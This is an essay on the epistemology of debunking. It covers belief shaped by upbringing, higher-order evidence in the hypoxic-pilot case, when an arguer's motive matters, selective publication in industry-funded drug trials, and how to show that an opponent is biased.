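There is also evidence against the reliability of religious experience that does not assume atheism. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, from the Gifford Lectures, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen observed that if Catholic experiences tend to happen in Catholic homes and Protestant ones in Protestant homes, both groups should be wary of what their experiences seem to tell them. Whichever church is right, such experiences have misled many people about the details. Plantinga held that sin has damaged the sense of the divine. That would explain the errors, but it would not give a Catholic any independent reason to think that her own experiences are accurate. The objection has little force, however, against the belief that some god exists, which both groups share.

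A critic can conclude, without taking a position on whether God exists, that a feeling of God's presence or the popularity of religion should carry little weight unless there is separate reason to trust it. But the critic can't conclude that a believer has no good grounds at all without examining her other grounds.

### Everyone grew up somewhere

Cohen's remark about Catholic and Protestant homes raises a difficulty for debunkers, because nearly everyone's convictions depend on where they grew up. Cohen himself came from a communist family in Montreal and remained a committed egalitarian. He imagined identical twins, separated at birth, who meet at twenty. One is a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic, and each realises that she would almost certainly hold her sister's faith if they had swapped homes as babies. Cohen thought the meeting should disturb them even though neither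 has heard a new argument. He thought the same applied to people without a twin, since anyone can imagine one.

He turned the worry into an argument with three premises:

1. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than another if you know that you lack good reason to.
2. You lack good reason if you cannot justifiably believe that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival view.
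3. Many people can see that their upbringing, and not any better grounds, explains why they hold their view rather than its rival.

It follows that many ordinary religious and political convictions are irrational. Cohen found this conclusion hard to believe but hard to refute, and he was not sure the argument was sound.

Cohen considered the reply that each community knows the case for its own view in more depth. A Marxist has heard better defences of Marxism than its opponents have, but they have presumably heard better defences of their own side, so the Marxist cannot tell from this which side is right. The political theorist Brian Barry replied that when two people see the same play and disagree about how good it is, neither seems irrational for keeping to their opinion. Cohen answered that this depends on how they explain the disagreement. Someone who believes she has better judgement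 than her friend can consistently stand by her verdict, but it is odd for her to persist if she thinks they differ only in background.

Cohen did not think that upbringing undermines every belief it produces. Someone who learned as a child that the earth is round would have believed it was flat if flat-earthers had raised him. He can ignore this because he has overwhelming grounds for his belief that do not depend on his upbringing.

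The problem also arises outside religion and politics. In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard to study philosophy. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. The distinction is between statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

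In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory is both a cause of his belief and his ground for it, so pointing it out doesn't undermine the belief. People who say "you just believe that because..." as an accusation are pointing to a cause that is not a ground. White doubted that discovering such a cause is in itself a reason for scepticism. On this view, what should bother Cohen is that intelligent people at Harvard disagree with him, and the story about graduate schools only draws his attention to them.

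Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that the worry can remain even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, their agreement would not reassure anyone who found out. She treats disagreement and suspicious origins as two kinds of evidence that one has made an error. This seems right, because the errors also differ in kind. When two people get different totals for a restaurant bill, someone has probably made a simple slip, whereas the pattern at Oxford and Harvard suggests a steady influence on everyone who studied there.

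Vavova's main example is an experiment on priming, the use of hidden cues to influence judgement. You watch a short video, read some data and leave convinced that contact with pets helps chronically ill patients. You then learn by email that half of the participants saw subliminal messages in the video, and that all of them misread the data in the intended direction. The experimenters will not say which half you were in. It would be absurd to reason that, since pet therapy works and you believe it works, you must have seen the video without the messages.

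Suppose you read some data and become convinced of a claim, then learn from an email that there was an even chance you had been primed to accept it. Suppose also that you began at 50%, that unprimed readers reach the right answer nine times out of ten, and that primed readers always come away convinced, whether or not the claim is true. Your confidence should have been 90% before the email and should be about 63% after it.

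The experimenter might also be under some hidden influence, but she has no particular reason to think so. Vavova concludes from this contrast that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it does not rely on the belief in question or on the arguments and evidence for it. She rejects the stricter rule that people should revise a belief whenever they lack independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. Nobody could satisfy that rule in general, because people cannot show that their thinking is reliable without relying on some of it.

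Vavova illustrates the difference with two conversations over coffee. In one, a friend remarks that you might both be brains in vats, with a machine producing your experience of the café. In the other, the friend confesses that they tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat. The confession gives you evidence that there is a 50% chance you are a brain in a vat, whereas the remark only raises a possibility that was always there.

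Under this rule, whether Cohen should have lost confidence depends on what he knew. Before he examined the distinction, he regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good places to learn philosophy. If there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound, then one of two equally good schools was leading most of its students into error, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. Vavova concludes that he should have become less confident. He could have kept his confidence if he had known, for example, that Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction was far more charismatic than anyone at Oxford, so that Harvard students were more likely to follow their teacher. The round-earther can also keep his confidence, since nothing gives him good independent reason to think he is mistaken.

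This answers the fear that debunking must undermine every belief with a history. But the rule awkwardly lets a fanatic whose beliefs all depend on a single doctrine escape a challenge that a more moderate believer has to face. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose other beliefs all rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he sets the distinction aside, he has nothing left with which to judge his own reliability, so the rule does not require him to revise. She accepts this, because something counts as evidence only given background beliefs that someone takes for granted.

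Many cases will be less clear than the priming experiment. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls them "gray cases", in which learning about an influence reasonably worries someone but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that the person instead has a reason to act, by enquiring further. For one of Cohen's twins, this might mean reading the best defence of her sister's church, which she has so far considered only in order to refute it.

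Debunking arguments can also undermine beliefs that the debunker wants to keep. Kahane's example is the philosopher Peter Singer, who suggests that people in the West may hold their views on abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. Friedrich Nietzsche would have seen Singer's own utilitarianism, with its equal concern for everyone's welfare, as another leftover of Christianity. Greene asks whether people can comfortably ignore distant children in need if evolution is the only reason they feel unmoved. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why people think they should help anybody at all. Joyce and the philosopher Sharon Street have extended the argument to all of morality, or even to all values. Kahane requires debunkers, at a minimum, to check first that the same influence, or a similar one, did not produce their own view.

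Debunking a moral belief also assumes that there is an independent moral truth for beliefs to track. Someone who thinks that values come from people's own deepest concerns can accept an evolutionary explanation of their moral beliefs and still keep them.

### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Vavova's rule requires people to assess their own reliability, and often nobody else is available to do it. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One’s Own (Epistemic) Case*, contrasts this with the legal principle that no one should be a judge in their own case. Someone who has just judged a female job candidate to be slightly less qualified may have to consider whether prejudice produced that opinion, using the same mind that formed it.

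Philosophers have studied this predicament through an example that Adam Elga devised. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (Schoenfield, 2025) gives a detailed version. A pilot is flying cargo from London to Philadelphia when her employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She thinks the chances are even, but after reading her gauges and working through the figures she becomes confident that she can make it. Ground control then tells her that for the past few minutes she has had hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that damages reasoning while everything feels normal. Pilots with hypoxia do no better than chance at this kind of problem. In fact she does not have hypoxia and her reasoning was correct, but she has every reason to trust ground control.

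The call gives her higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well she has assessed her evidence. It contains no information about the fuel, and the gauges are working. Philosophers disagree about whether she should go back to 50%.

David Christensen and Elga think that she should lose her confidence, and Vavova's rule has the same result. One argument for this treats reasoning like any other instrument. Suppose that someone gives a statement probability *P*, and that an instrument then indicates that the statement is true. If the instrument is right with probability *r*, whether the statement is true or false, the new probability is

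*Pr* / (*Pr* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *r*)).

With *P* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.9, the result is 0.9. When *r* is 0.5, the result is always *P*, just as the shopper stayed at 20% after hearing the recommendation of an assistant on commission. By the same reasoning, the pilot should return to 50%.

A second argument is that the alternative would let her rule out hypoxia too easily. She could reason that the gauges show there is enough fuel, that she concluded there was enough fuel, and that her thinking must therefore be fine. A pilot who had hypoxia and had got the sum wrong could reason the same way with equal conviction. If every pilot who received such a call trusted her own answer, about half would be wrong.

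Thomas Kelly's early work on disagreement suggests the opposite verdict. In 2005 he argued that what people should believe depends on the evidence and arguments about the subject, and that the opinions people have formed in response to that evidence add little. On this view, the pilot's readings support the conclusion that she has enough fuel just as strongly after the call as before it. Vavova objects that a view of this kind would let someone who learned that a hypnotist had made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine ignore the discovery, since it is a fact about her and not about Maine. Kelly later moved to a middle position, on which both the evidence about the subject and people's opinions about it count. A pilot who calculated correctly may then keep more confidence than one who made a mistake, although neither can tell which of the two she is. Whether this is a fault depends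 on whether a person must be able to recognise her own rationality.

Michael Titelbaum starts from the principle that it is never rational to hold a belief while also believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose the gauge readings make it rational for the pilot to be confident, and ground control's call makes it rational for her to believe that rationality forbids that confidence. She would then be rational in holding the combination that the principle rules out. Titelbaum concludes that misleading evidence cannot make it rational to be wrong about what rationality requires. A defender of lower confidence can accept the principle and deny that the pilot ever faces this conflict. On this view, the readings alone support confidence, the readings and the call together support 50%, and she can know both without any mistake about rationality.

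Maria Lasonen-Aarnio asks what rule the pilot would then be following. It cannot just be "believe what the gauges support", so the pilot needs a second rule for what to do after a warning about hypoxia. But the pilot might also get evidence of having misapplied the second rule, and would then need a third. Either the series never ends, or it ends with a rule that people should follow even when they have reason to think they are misapplying it. If there can be such a rule, it is unclear why the original rule about gauges could not be one. Schoenfield does not find this kind of regress threatening, because such doubts can apply to some complicated reasoning without applying to every inference.

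Lasonen-Aarnio can still explain why it seems wrong for the pilot to ignore the call. The pilot's belief may be exactly what her evidence supports but may still show a bad disposition, since people who dismiss warnings like this one usually go wrong. Lasonen-Aarnio develops the distinction between evaluating a person's dispositions and evaluating the belief itself in a 2021 paper.

The resisters have an argument from probability theory, which Christensen himself helped to identify. Before she boards, the pilot thinks that readings like these would make it very likely that she had enough fuel. She does not think that the state of her brain affects how much fuel is in the tank. So she already thinks that, given these readings, she would very likely have enough even if she were short of oxygen. The standard rule for learning is to adopt the probability one had already assigned conditional on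 the new evidence, and by that rule she should ignore ground control. If she goes back to 50% instead, she is in the strange position of expecting to be more accurate by using part of her evidence than by using all of it.

Schoenfield argues that the comparison with instruments, which seemed to avoid this problem, breaks down. Learning that an instrument is faulty returns people to the opinion they held before using it. For the pilot to end at 50%, she must therefore have started with no opinion about whether these readings support her having enough fuel. But if having no opinion was rational, the readings by themselves did not support it, and the example assumed that they did. Someone could reply that the readings support it only together with her judgement about them. But then a pilot who understood the theory would know that the readings alone support nothing, and could not sincerely judge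 that they do.

Several philosophers have recently tried to keep what is right on both sides by drawing a distinction. Smithies (2022) separated the standards for an ideal thinker from those for ordinary ones. Staffel (2025) separated the provisional attitudes people hold while still working something out from the conclusions they settle on. Schoenfield distinguishes the opinion a person would give within seconds from the one she would reach after long reflection. Normally, when forming the quick opinion, she defers to the reflective one as she would to an expert. The call from ground control gives the pilot reason to stop deferring, so she goes back to having no view. This explains what people do when they take such a warning seriously, although Schoenfield does not offer it as a theory of how an ideal thinker would respond.

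The case for lower confidence is strongest as advice to the person in the cockpit, who has to act and can check her reasoning only by reasoning further. The case also depends on the quality of ground control's information. Ground control tells her what specific impairment she had, when she had it, and the known error rate for this kind of problem. Someone who tells an opponent "you only believe that because you are frightened" seldom has comparable information, and must establish the fear and its effects before the opponent is obliged to lower their confidence in the same way.

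The staff at ground control, unlike the pilot, have no reason to doubt their own reasoning, so her oxygen supply has no bearing on what they should think about the fuel. If she reads the gauges to them over the radio, they can do the calculation themselves.

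## Does the arguer's motive matter once the argument can be examined?

If the pilot reads her gauges out over the radio, the controllers can work out whether the fuel will last. Their answer will be the same whether she is short of oxygen or badly wants to reach Los Angeles. Most arguments are harder to check without relying on the person who makes them. A listener may not be able to follow every step, or may follow them all but be unable to tell what the speaker left out. The speaker's motive can matter in both situations, for different reasons.

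### How an argument can make its author irrelevant

Yudkowsky argued for ignoring the speaker in his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In his first example, Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each make a surprising claim about rocks. Arthur, a listener, gives Barry's claim a 90% chance of being true and Charles's 10%. In the second, David and Ernie each make a surprising claim about physics. David explains his in detail with references, while Ernie's explanation needs several leaps of faith, and Arthur gives David's claim 90% and Ernie's 10%.

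Arthur now asks for the information he was missing. Barry and Charles give him equally good technical cases, and he checks the references. He also learns that David and Ernie have the same credentials. Barry's lead over Charles almost disappears, but David keeps his lead over Ernie. The argument is still useful to people who already know the speaker's authority, but the authority adds little once they know the whole argument.

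Probability theory can explain this difference. One piece of information "screens off" another if it makes the other irrelevant to a question. In Yudkowsky's example, a garden sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change that estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

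Yudkowsky puts truth, argument and expert opinion in a similar chain:

truth → argument → expert belief

If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who meet those arguments tend to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that a good argument exists, which is in turn a sign that the claim is true. Once the listener knows how good the argument is, the expert's belief has nothing to add:

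P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation means that the claim's probability given both the argument and the expert's opinion is the same as its probability given the argument alone.

The equation follows from the likelihood ratio. To weigh the argument and the expert's belief together, a listener divides the probability of finding both if the claim is true by the probability of finding both if it is false:

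[P(argument | true) × P(expert | argument)] / [P(argument | false) × P(expert | argument)]

In this chain, the expert responds only to the argument, so P(expert | argument) is the same in the numerator and denominator and cancels.

Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. There is an 80% chance that a good argument for it exists if it is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. An expert has a 90% chance of believing the claim if there is a good argument, and a 10% chance if there isn't. A listener who knows only that the expert believes the claim should give it a 74% chance of being true. A listener who has established for herself that the argument is good should give it an 80% chance, whether or not the expert agrees.

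The expert's motives also stop mattering once the argument can be examined. A bribe may make an expert more likely to endorse the claim, but it doesn't change whether the argument is good. Someone who has worked through a proof and found it correct has no less reason to believe it after learning that a company paid the mathematician.

### Readers who can follow only part of the argument

The equation holds only for a listener who can assess the whole argument. Yudkowsky says that to anyone else the technical steps are "just impressive noises", and whether to believe them depends a great deal on who is making them. He also assumes that the argument is complete, so Arthur can ignore Ernie's credentials only if Ernie has given him every step and source that Ernie relied on.

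Most readers can follow some of an argument. Suppose a reader would approve of a good argument with probability 0.9, but of a bad one with probability 0.5, because she misses errors in the parts she can't follow. Suppose also that her mistakes are independent of the expert's and that the other probabilities are as before.

| What the reader knows | If she can assess all of the argument | If she can assess part of it |
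|---|---|---|
| The argument seems good to her | 80% | 59% |
| It seems good, and the expert believes the claim | 80% | 77% |
| It seems good, and the expert rejects the claim | 80% | 30% |
| It seems good, and the expert would endorse any claim for money | 80% | 59% |

When the reader who can assess only part of the argument learns that the expert's opinion can be bought, her confidence in the claim falls from 77% to 59%. She loses all the confidence she had drawn from the expert's judgement but keeps what came from her own assessment of the argument. The better she understands the argument, the less the discovery should lower her confidence.

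Even capable readers rely on experts a little. Yudkowsky points out that a good authority is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, and studying the evidence a speaker considered does not show listeners what the speaker missed. Some steps in an argument also depend on intuitions that take thirty years of experience to acquire. He would therefore trust a statement about Bayesian probability slightly more if it came from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a standard work on the subject, than if it came from himself. The advantage is small, though. Because "algebra trumps authority", Yudkowsky was once able to find a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

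Commenters on *Argument Screens Off Authority* disagreed about how often its condition holds. An early one objected that people seldom give a full technical case to an audience able to understand it, and that the arguments they present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought people tend to trust authority too much when they could partly evaluate the arguments themselves. Seventeen years later, another commenter thought much of the public now makes the opposite mistake, because popular cranks explain things better than most experts and their audiences wrongly believe they can follow all the technical steps. A partial check may miss a single flaw that ruins the argument.

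Neither of them had measurements, but the table shows how far the later commenter's mistake could mislead a reader. A reader who can assess only part of an argument but believes she can assess all of it will stay at 80% when the expert rejects the claim, although she should be at 30%.

### Choosing which true things to say

A reader can understand every reason she is given and still be misled if someone with an interest in the conclusion chose those reasons. A hired advocate starts with a conclusion and looks for evidence to suit it, instead of drawing the conclusion from the evidence. Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* gives the example of two boxes, exactly one of which contains a diamond. A curious inquirer studies the markings on the boxes and then writes down how likely it is that the diamond is in box B. A "clever arguer" works for whichever owner pays more and writes the conclusion first.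 That written conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. But the reasons the arguer then lists may all be true, and a buyer who cannot see the boxes has nothing else to go on.

How strongly an arguer's reasons support a claim depends on how the arguer chose them. Suppose scientists have run ten tests of a claim, and each test favours it with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. A reader picks three tests at random and finds that all three favour the claim. Each result multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the three together multiply the odds by about 3.4. If she first thought the claim was 50% likely to be true, she should now think it is 77% likely.

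Now suppose an advocate picks the three results, and shows the reader three favourable ones whenever he has them. She learns only that at least three of the ten tests were favourable, which has probability 0.988 if the claim is true and 0.833 if it is false. The ratio is 1.19, so she should raise her confidence in the claim only from 50% to 54%. She cannot see the other seven results, and she could repeat the three tests without finding anything wrong, because each result she was shown is accurate.

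If the advocate had twenty tests to choose from, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.004, because he would almost certainly find three good results even if the claim were false.

The same three results can even count against the claim. Suppose the reader knows that there were ten tests and that this advocate always shows every favourable result he has. Then the other seven results must have been unfavourable, and her confidence in the claim should fall from 50% to 16%.

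Yudkowsky illustrates the general point in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that is biased towards either heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The listener cannot tell which way the coin is biased without knowing why the speaker mentioned those three flips. She has learned that a person following some rule chose to report them, and she has to ask how likely that report would be under each bias.

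He applies this to the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find money behind it. The contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. What the contestant should do next depends on the host's rule for opening doors, even though the room is empty in each case. If the host always opens a door with nothing behind it, the contestant should switch to door 3. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the right one, the contestant should stay with door 1.

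Motive matters here because it is a clue to the rule the advocate used to select evidence. The clue is incomplete, since a reader may know that an advocate wants to make a sale without knowing whether he had ten tests to choose from or twenty. Evidence from an advocate with a motive still has some value. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023), a short reply to Yudkowsky, points out that making a convincing case takes work, and that for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources cannot do it. This is why the advocate's three results multiply the odds by 1.19 instead of leaving them unchanged. Silence is informative for the same reason. If an advocate with ten tests cannot produce even three good results, the reader's confidence in the claim should drop from 50% to about 7%.

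In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional view that competition between people with something to gain brings out all the information a decision-maker needs. They assumed that she can verify what she is told, so the parties can hide facts but not invent them. They found that one interested party may be enough if she is strategically sophisticated and knows which facts are relevant and what the party wants. In the example of the ten tests, she could announce that she will count as unfavourable any result she is not shown. An advocate with six good results would then do best to show all six, and she would know that the other four were unfavourable.

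A decision-maker who is naive or poorly informed cannot do this, and Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally solve the problem, though it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Courts rely on a similar idea, since either the prosecution or the defence will have a reason to bring up any given piece of evidence.

Opposed advocates must be allowed to show enough of the evidence, however. Suppose the advocate on each side may show three of the ten results, and does so whenever at least three favour that side. Both will be able to do this about 82% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, so a reader who has heard three accurate results from each side is back at 50%, even if the ten results split seven to three. If the advocates could show everything that helped them, she would see all ten results.

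Suspicion of selection is easy to abuse, because a person can use it to dismiss any unwelcome argument. Yudkowsky warns against this. Someone annoyed by a contrary argument has probably already taken a side and knows that side's best arguments. They have no reason to suppose that the speaker is hiding more evidence for that side, so they have to face the evidence the speaker gave them. Someone hearing about a question for the first time, and from one side only, has much better reason to be wary.

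### Drug companies and missing trials

Clinical trials show how much selection matters in practice. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, still cites Cochrane's ratio of 1.34 for favourable conclusions in industry-sponsored studies. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.19 to 1.51. The interval for favourable results on whether a treatment works was 1.17 to 1.37. For results on harms, the reviewers had only four papers, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show whether sponsorship makes any difference.

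A well-informed reader can catch some of the ways a company might favour its own drug. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* describes work by Rochon and colleagues on trials that compared drugs at non-equivalent doses, most of which gave the company's drug at the higher dose. A pharmacologist could notice that in the published paper, but reading published papers carefully won't reveal a trial that was never published. The same article mentions a company that tried to stop publication of a study showing that its HIV vaccine was no better than a placebo.

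The economist Tamar Oostrom tried to find out which of these problems matters more. Ordinary comparisons of sponsored and unsponsored trials mix several effects together, because companies may fund trials of better drugs or choose weaker drugs to compete against, and she found that they do both. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) therefore compares trials that tested the same antidepressants or antipsychotics against each other but had different funders. For example, Wyeth sold the antidepressant Effexor, and Eli Lilly sold Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three trials with other funding. All of these trials were randomised, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug.

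Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial than when it was tested against the same competitors without that sponsorship. The gap was 39% among pairs of drugs that had at least one trial without a commercial sponsor, and 83% when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials, in which rival companies wanted opposite results.

She then checked trial features that a careful reader would look at, including length, doses, number of patients, and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness. Together these accounted for about 4% of the effect of sponsorship, though the estimate is imprecise and the true share could be as high as 45%. Sponsors may also have made choices that she could not observe, such as selecting patients who were likely to keep taking their pills.

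Missing trials seemed to explain much more. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, and sponsored drugs that did badly were especially likely to be in them. Adding these trials reduced the effect of sponsorship by 20%. But there are probably many more that she could not find. Of 163 relevant antidepressant trials that researchers had registered in advance between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in her data. If each unpublished trial she found represented four like it, the effect would fall by about half. If, for every trial in her data, published or not, the funder had run three more and withheld them, the effect would fall by about 90%. These are rough calculations with large margins of error, and they assume that the trials she could not find resemble the unpublished ones she found.

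The companies in this account behave much like the advocate with ten tests. A doctor who reads a sponsored trial and finds it sound may be right about that trial and still overestimate the drug. The remedy is to find out how many trials were run. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register trials before enrolling patients, and Oostrom found that sponsorship had a smaller effect after the rule came in. Other things also changed in those years, but the drop is what one would expect if selective publication was the main cause of the sponsorship effect.

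Psychiatric drugs may be an unusually bad case. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) pooled research that compared 2,725 trials across many treatments and found no reliable overall link between commercial funding and the size of the reported benefit. They then separated trials that merely had commercial funding from those where the funder was in a position to influence the work. Trials with a high risk of such influence exaggerated the benefit by 12% on average, with an uncertainty range of 3% to 21%. The same group has assembled a larger database, described in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues). A preliminary analysis of part of it suggests that commercially funded trials exaggerate benefits by about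 10%.

In smaller fields, the evidence may not settle the matter. According to *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of hand surgery, the main result was positive in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

A critic who says "the company paid for it" is therefore citing something that predicts results, but how strongly it does so depends on the field and on what the company could control. The criticism is more informative if the critic can add that the company designed the trial, analysed the data or could withhold the results.

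### Whether readers discount by the right amount

The experiments on claims like the one about Dr Martinez's foot powder show how readers respond to such information. Barnes and colleagues compared the effects of their six criticisms by dividing each one's average shift in opinion by how much the shifts varied from reader to reader. Psychologists conventionally call a result of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

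Among the students, a flaw in the study had an effect of 0.44, a conflict of interest 0.41 and a poor education 0.05. Among the adults, who were on average twice as old and came from 39 states, the flaw had an effect of 0.39, the conflict of interest 0.58 and the poor education 0.06. The difference between the flaw and the conflict of interest was not statistically reliable in either group.

Fraud in the study itself did no more damage than a missing control group, which surprised the psychologists. They had predicted that criticism of the data would do more damage than criticism of the scientist alone, and that fraud in the study would do the most because it discredits both. They suggest that once one criticism has destroyed readers' trust, another can do little further damage. That would also be a sensible way to reason, because if a study cannot support its conclusion, it hardly matters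 whether the person who ran it is honest.

It is less clear that readers should have treated a conflict of interest as seriously as a flaw in the study. They had one sentence about each claim and could not examine the research, so they had no argument that could have made facts about the scientist irrelevant. They were relying on his word, and both criticisms gave them reason to rely on it less.

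Cochrane's figures give a rough idea of how much less a conflict of interest should reduce confidence in a claim than a fatal flaw should. Suppose that half of all such claims are true, and that independent studies reach favourable conclusions 60% of the time and sponsored ones 80% of the time. Even if every true claim gets a favourable conclusion, a claim has an 83% chance of being true when an independent study supports it and a 63% chance when a sponsored one does. A study so flawed that it shows nothing would leave the chance at 50%. On these assumptions, the conflict of interest should reduce confidence a bit less than two thirds as much as a fatal flaw.

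Readers who discounted the two equally were probably too hard on the consultant or too easy on the study, though not wildly wrong. The comparison is loose, because Cochrane looked at who sponsored studies, while Dr Martinez was only a paid consultant to the manufacturer. A study without a control group may also still have some value.

Some readers might have missed the significance of a technical flaw, which would make the conflict of interest look more influential than it is. Barnes and colleagues think this unlikely, because earlier research found that even adolescents can spot such flaws unaided, and here the text pointed them out. They also mention that Wolters and colleagues studied scientists and found that the quality of a researcher's methods mattered much more to credibility than the source of funding. That fits Yudkowsky's account, because scientists are better able to judge methods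 for themselves. A direct test of his account would let people read and assess the whole study before learning who had paid the author.

In disputes covered by the news, the person casting doubt often has an interest in the outcome. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on such disputes, with 105 students, 110 people from 22 countries and 105 Australian adults. Each person read sixteen short articles in which a scientist reported a finding and someone else called it "debatable". The psychologists varied whether this critic worked in the relevant field and whether the critic had a vested interest. For example, one critic of a biomedical claim worked either for a producer of weight-loss pills or for a university.

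The critic's expertise made a difference in all three groups. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students' belief in the finding averaged 5.54 when the critic was an expert in the field and 6.19 when the critic was an expert in another field. Readers in Barnes's experiments had ignored a poor education and a reputation for sloppiness, but these results suggest that readers are not indifferent to competence in general. They may just find it easier to see why a microbiologist's opinion about bird evolution should count for less.

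The students believed the finding more when its critic had a vested interest (an average of 6.06) than when the critic did not (5.67). In the other two groups, the vested interest had no reliable effect on belief on average. The Australian adults rated critics with a vested interest as less trustworthy than the others (3.96 out of 10, compared with 4.95), but they did not put more faith in the finding those critics disputed.

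This looks like a mistake. The critics gave no argument, so their word was the only evidence against the finding. When Simon discredits Herbert in Pollock's example, the old evidence about white swans regains its force, and discrediting these critics should have had a similar effect. The readers have one excuse, which is that the articles mentioned the interest only in passing, as part of the critic's job title or affiliation. When van Antwerpen and colleagues asked the Australians about each critic, they were right on average about the vested interest in 12 of the 16 articles and about expertise in nearly 14.

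Other psychologists have compared people's reactions to personal attacks with what Bayes' theorem implies. Harris, Hsu and Madsen, in *Because Hitler did it!* (2012), studied the argument that a policy must be bad because Hitler favoured it. The argument's strength depends on how likely Hitler was to favour bad policies compared with good ones (the likelihood ratio). The researchers asked people to estimate the relevant probabilities, calculated how convincing the argument should be given those estimates, and found that people's ratings were close to the calculated values. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015) also used a Bayesian model to study how personal attacks lead people to discount testimony.

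In their last experiment, Harris, Hsu and Madsen gave participants the frequencies, and people's ratings again came close to the values given by Bayes' theorem. But readers deciding how far to trust Dr Martinez had no figures for how often paid consultants or independent scientists endorse products that do not work.

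## What does it take to show that an opponent is biased?

To show that an opponent is biased, a critic needs evidence about how that person forms opinions, and the evidence must not depend on the critic being right about the dispute. A documented consulting fee can meet this test. Most charges of bias, however, concern loyalties, hopes or resentments that the critic has inferred largely from the disagreement itself.

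The American philosopher Hilary Putnam talked about politics at length with his colleague Robert Nozick, but they never settled their differences. Putnam eventually decided that a "complex of emotions and judgments" had deprived Nozick of a certain kind of political sensitivity. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, calls this way of discounting someone's word "debunking". A debunker starts from the premise that a person is biased about some question and concludes that there is reason to put less confidence in what they say about it, but the difficult part is establishing the premise.

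In Ballantyne's sense, biased people tend to form inaccurate or unreasonable opinions on a question, though they may be right on a given occasion. A critic therefore has to show this tendency, and one mistaken opinion is poor evidence of it. People can also be unreliable without being biased, as they would be if a demon deceived them about everything.

### Four arguments for the charge

Ballantyne examines four ways of arguing that an opponent is biased. In the crudest, which Ballantyne calls "dogmatic dismissal", the critic starts from her own opinion and infers that her opponent is wrong. Since she considers him as well informed and capable as she is, and thinks he has not made a careless slip, she concludes that he must be biased. Anyone with reasons for a view could use this argument against every opponent, including people who know far more, and would never have to change their mind.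 Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging, and Epistemic Self-Criticism* defends a requirement that rules it out, namely that people assess an opponent's credentials independently of their own initial reasoning about the disputed matter.

A better argument appeals to evidence so strong that only one opinion is reasonable. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen concludes that members of the Flat Earth Society who are clever, sincere and familiar with the photographs from space are "intellectually perverse". Ballantyne accepts that such arguments sometimes work, but few of the disputes people care about involve evidence this strong. Putnam, for example, had no evidence that would settle his argument with Nozick. A critic with such evidence also has less need to discuss anyone's psychology, because they can use the evidence to answer the claim directly.

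Another way to show bias is to point to a factor known to distort judgement. In an example of Christensen's, you attend a contest for high-school musicians and become convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, but you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably give his opinion less weight, because most parents would struggle to judge their own child's performance impartially. This reason doesn't depend on how well Kirsten played.

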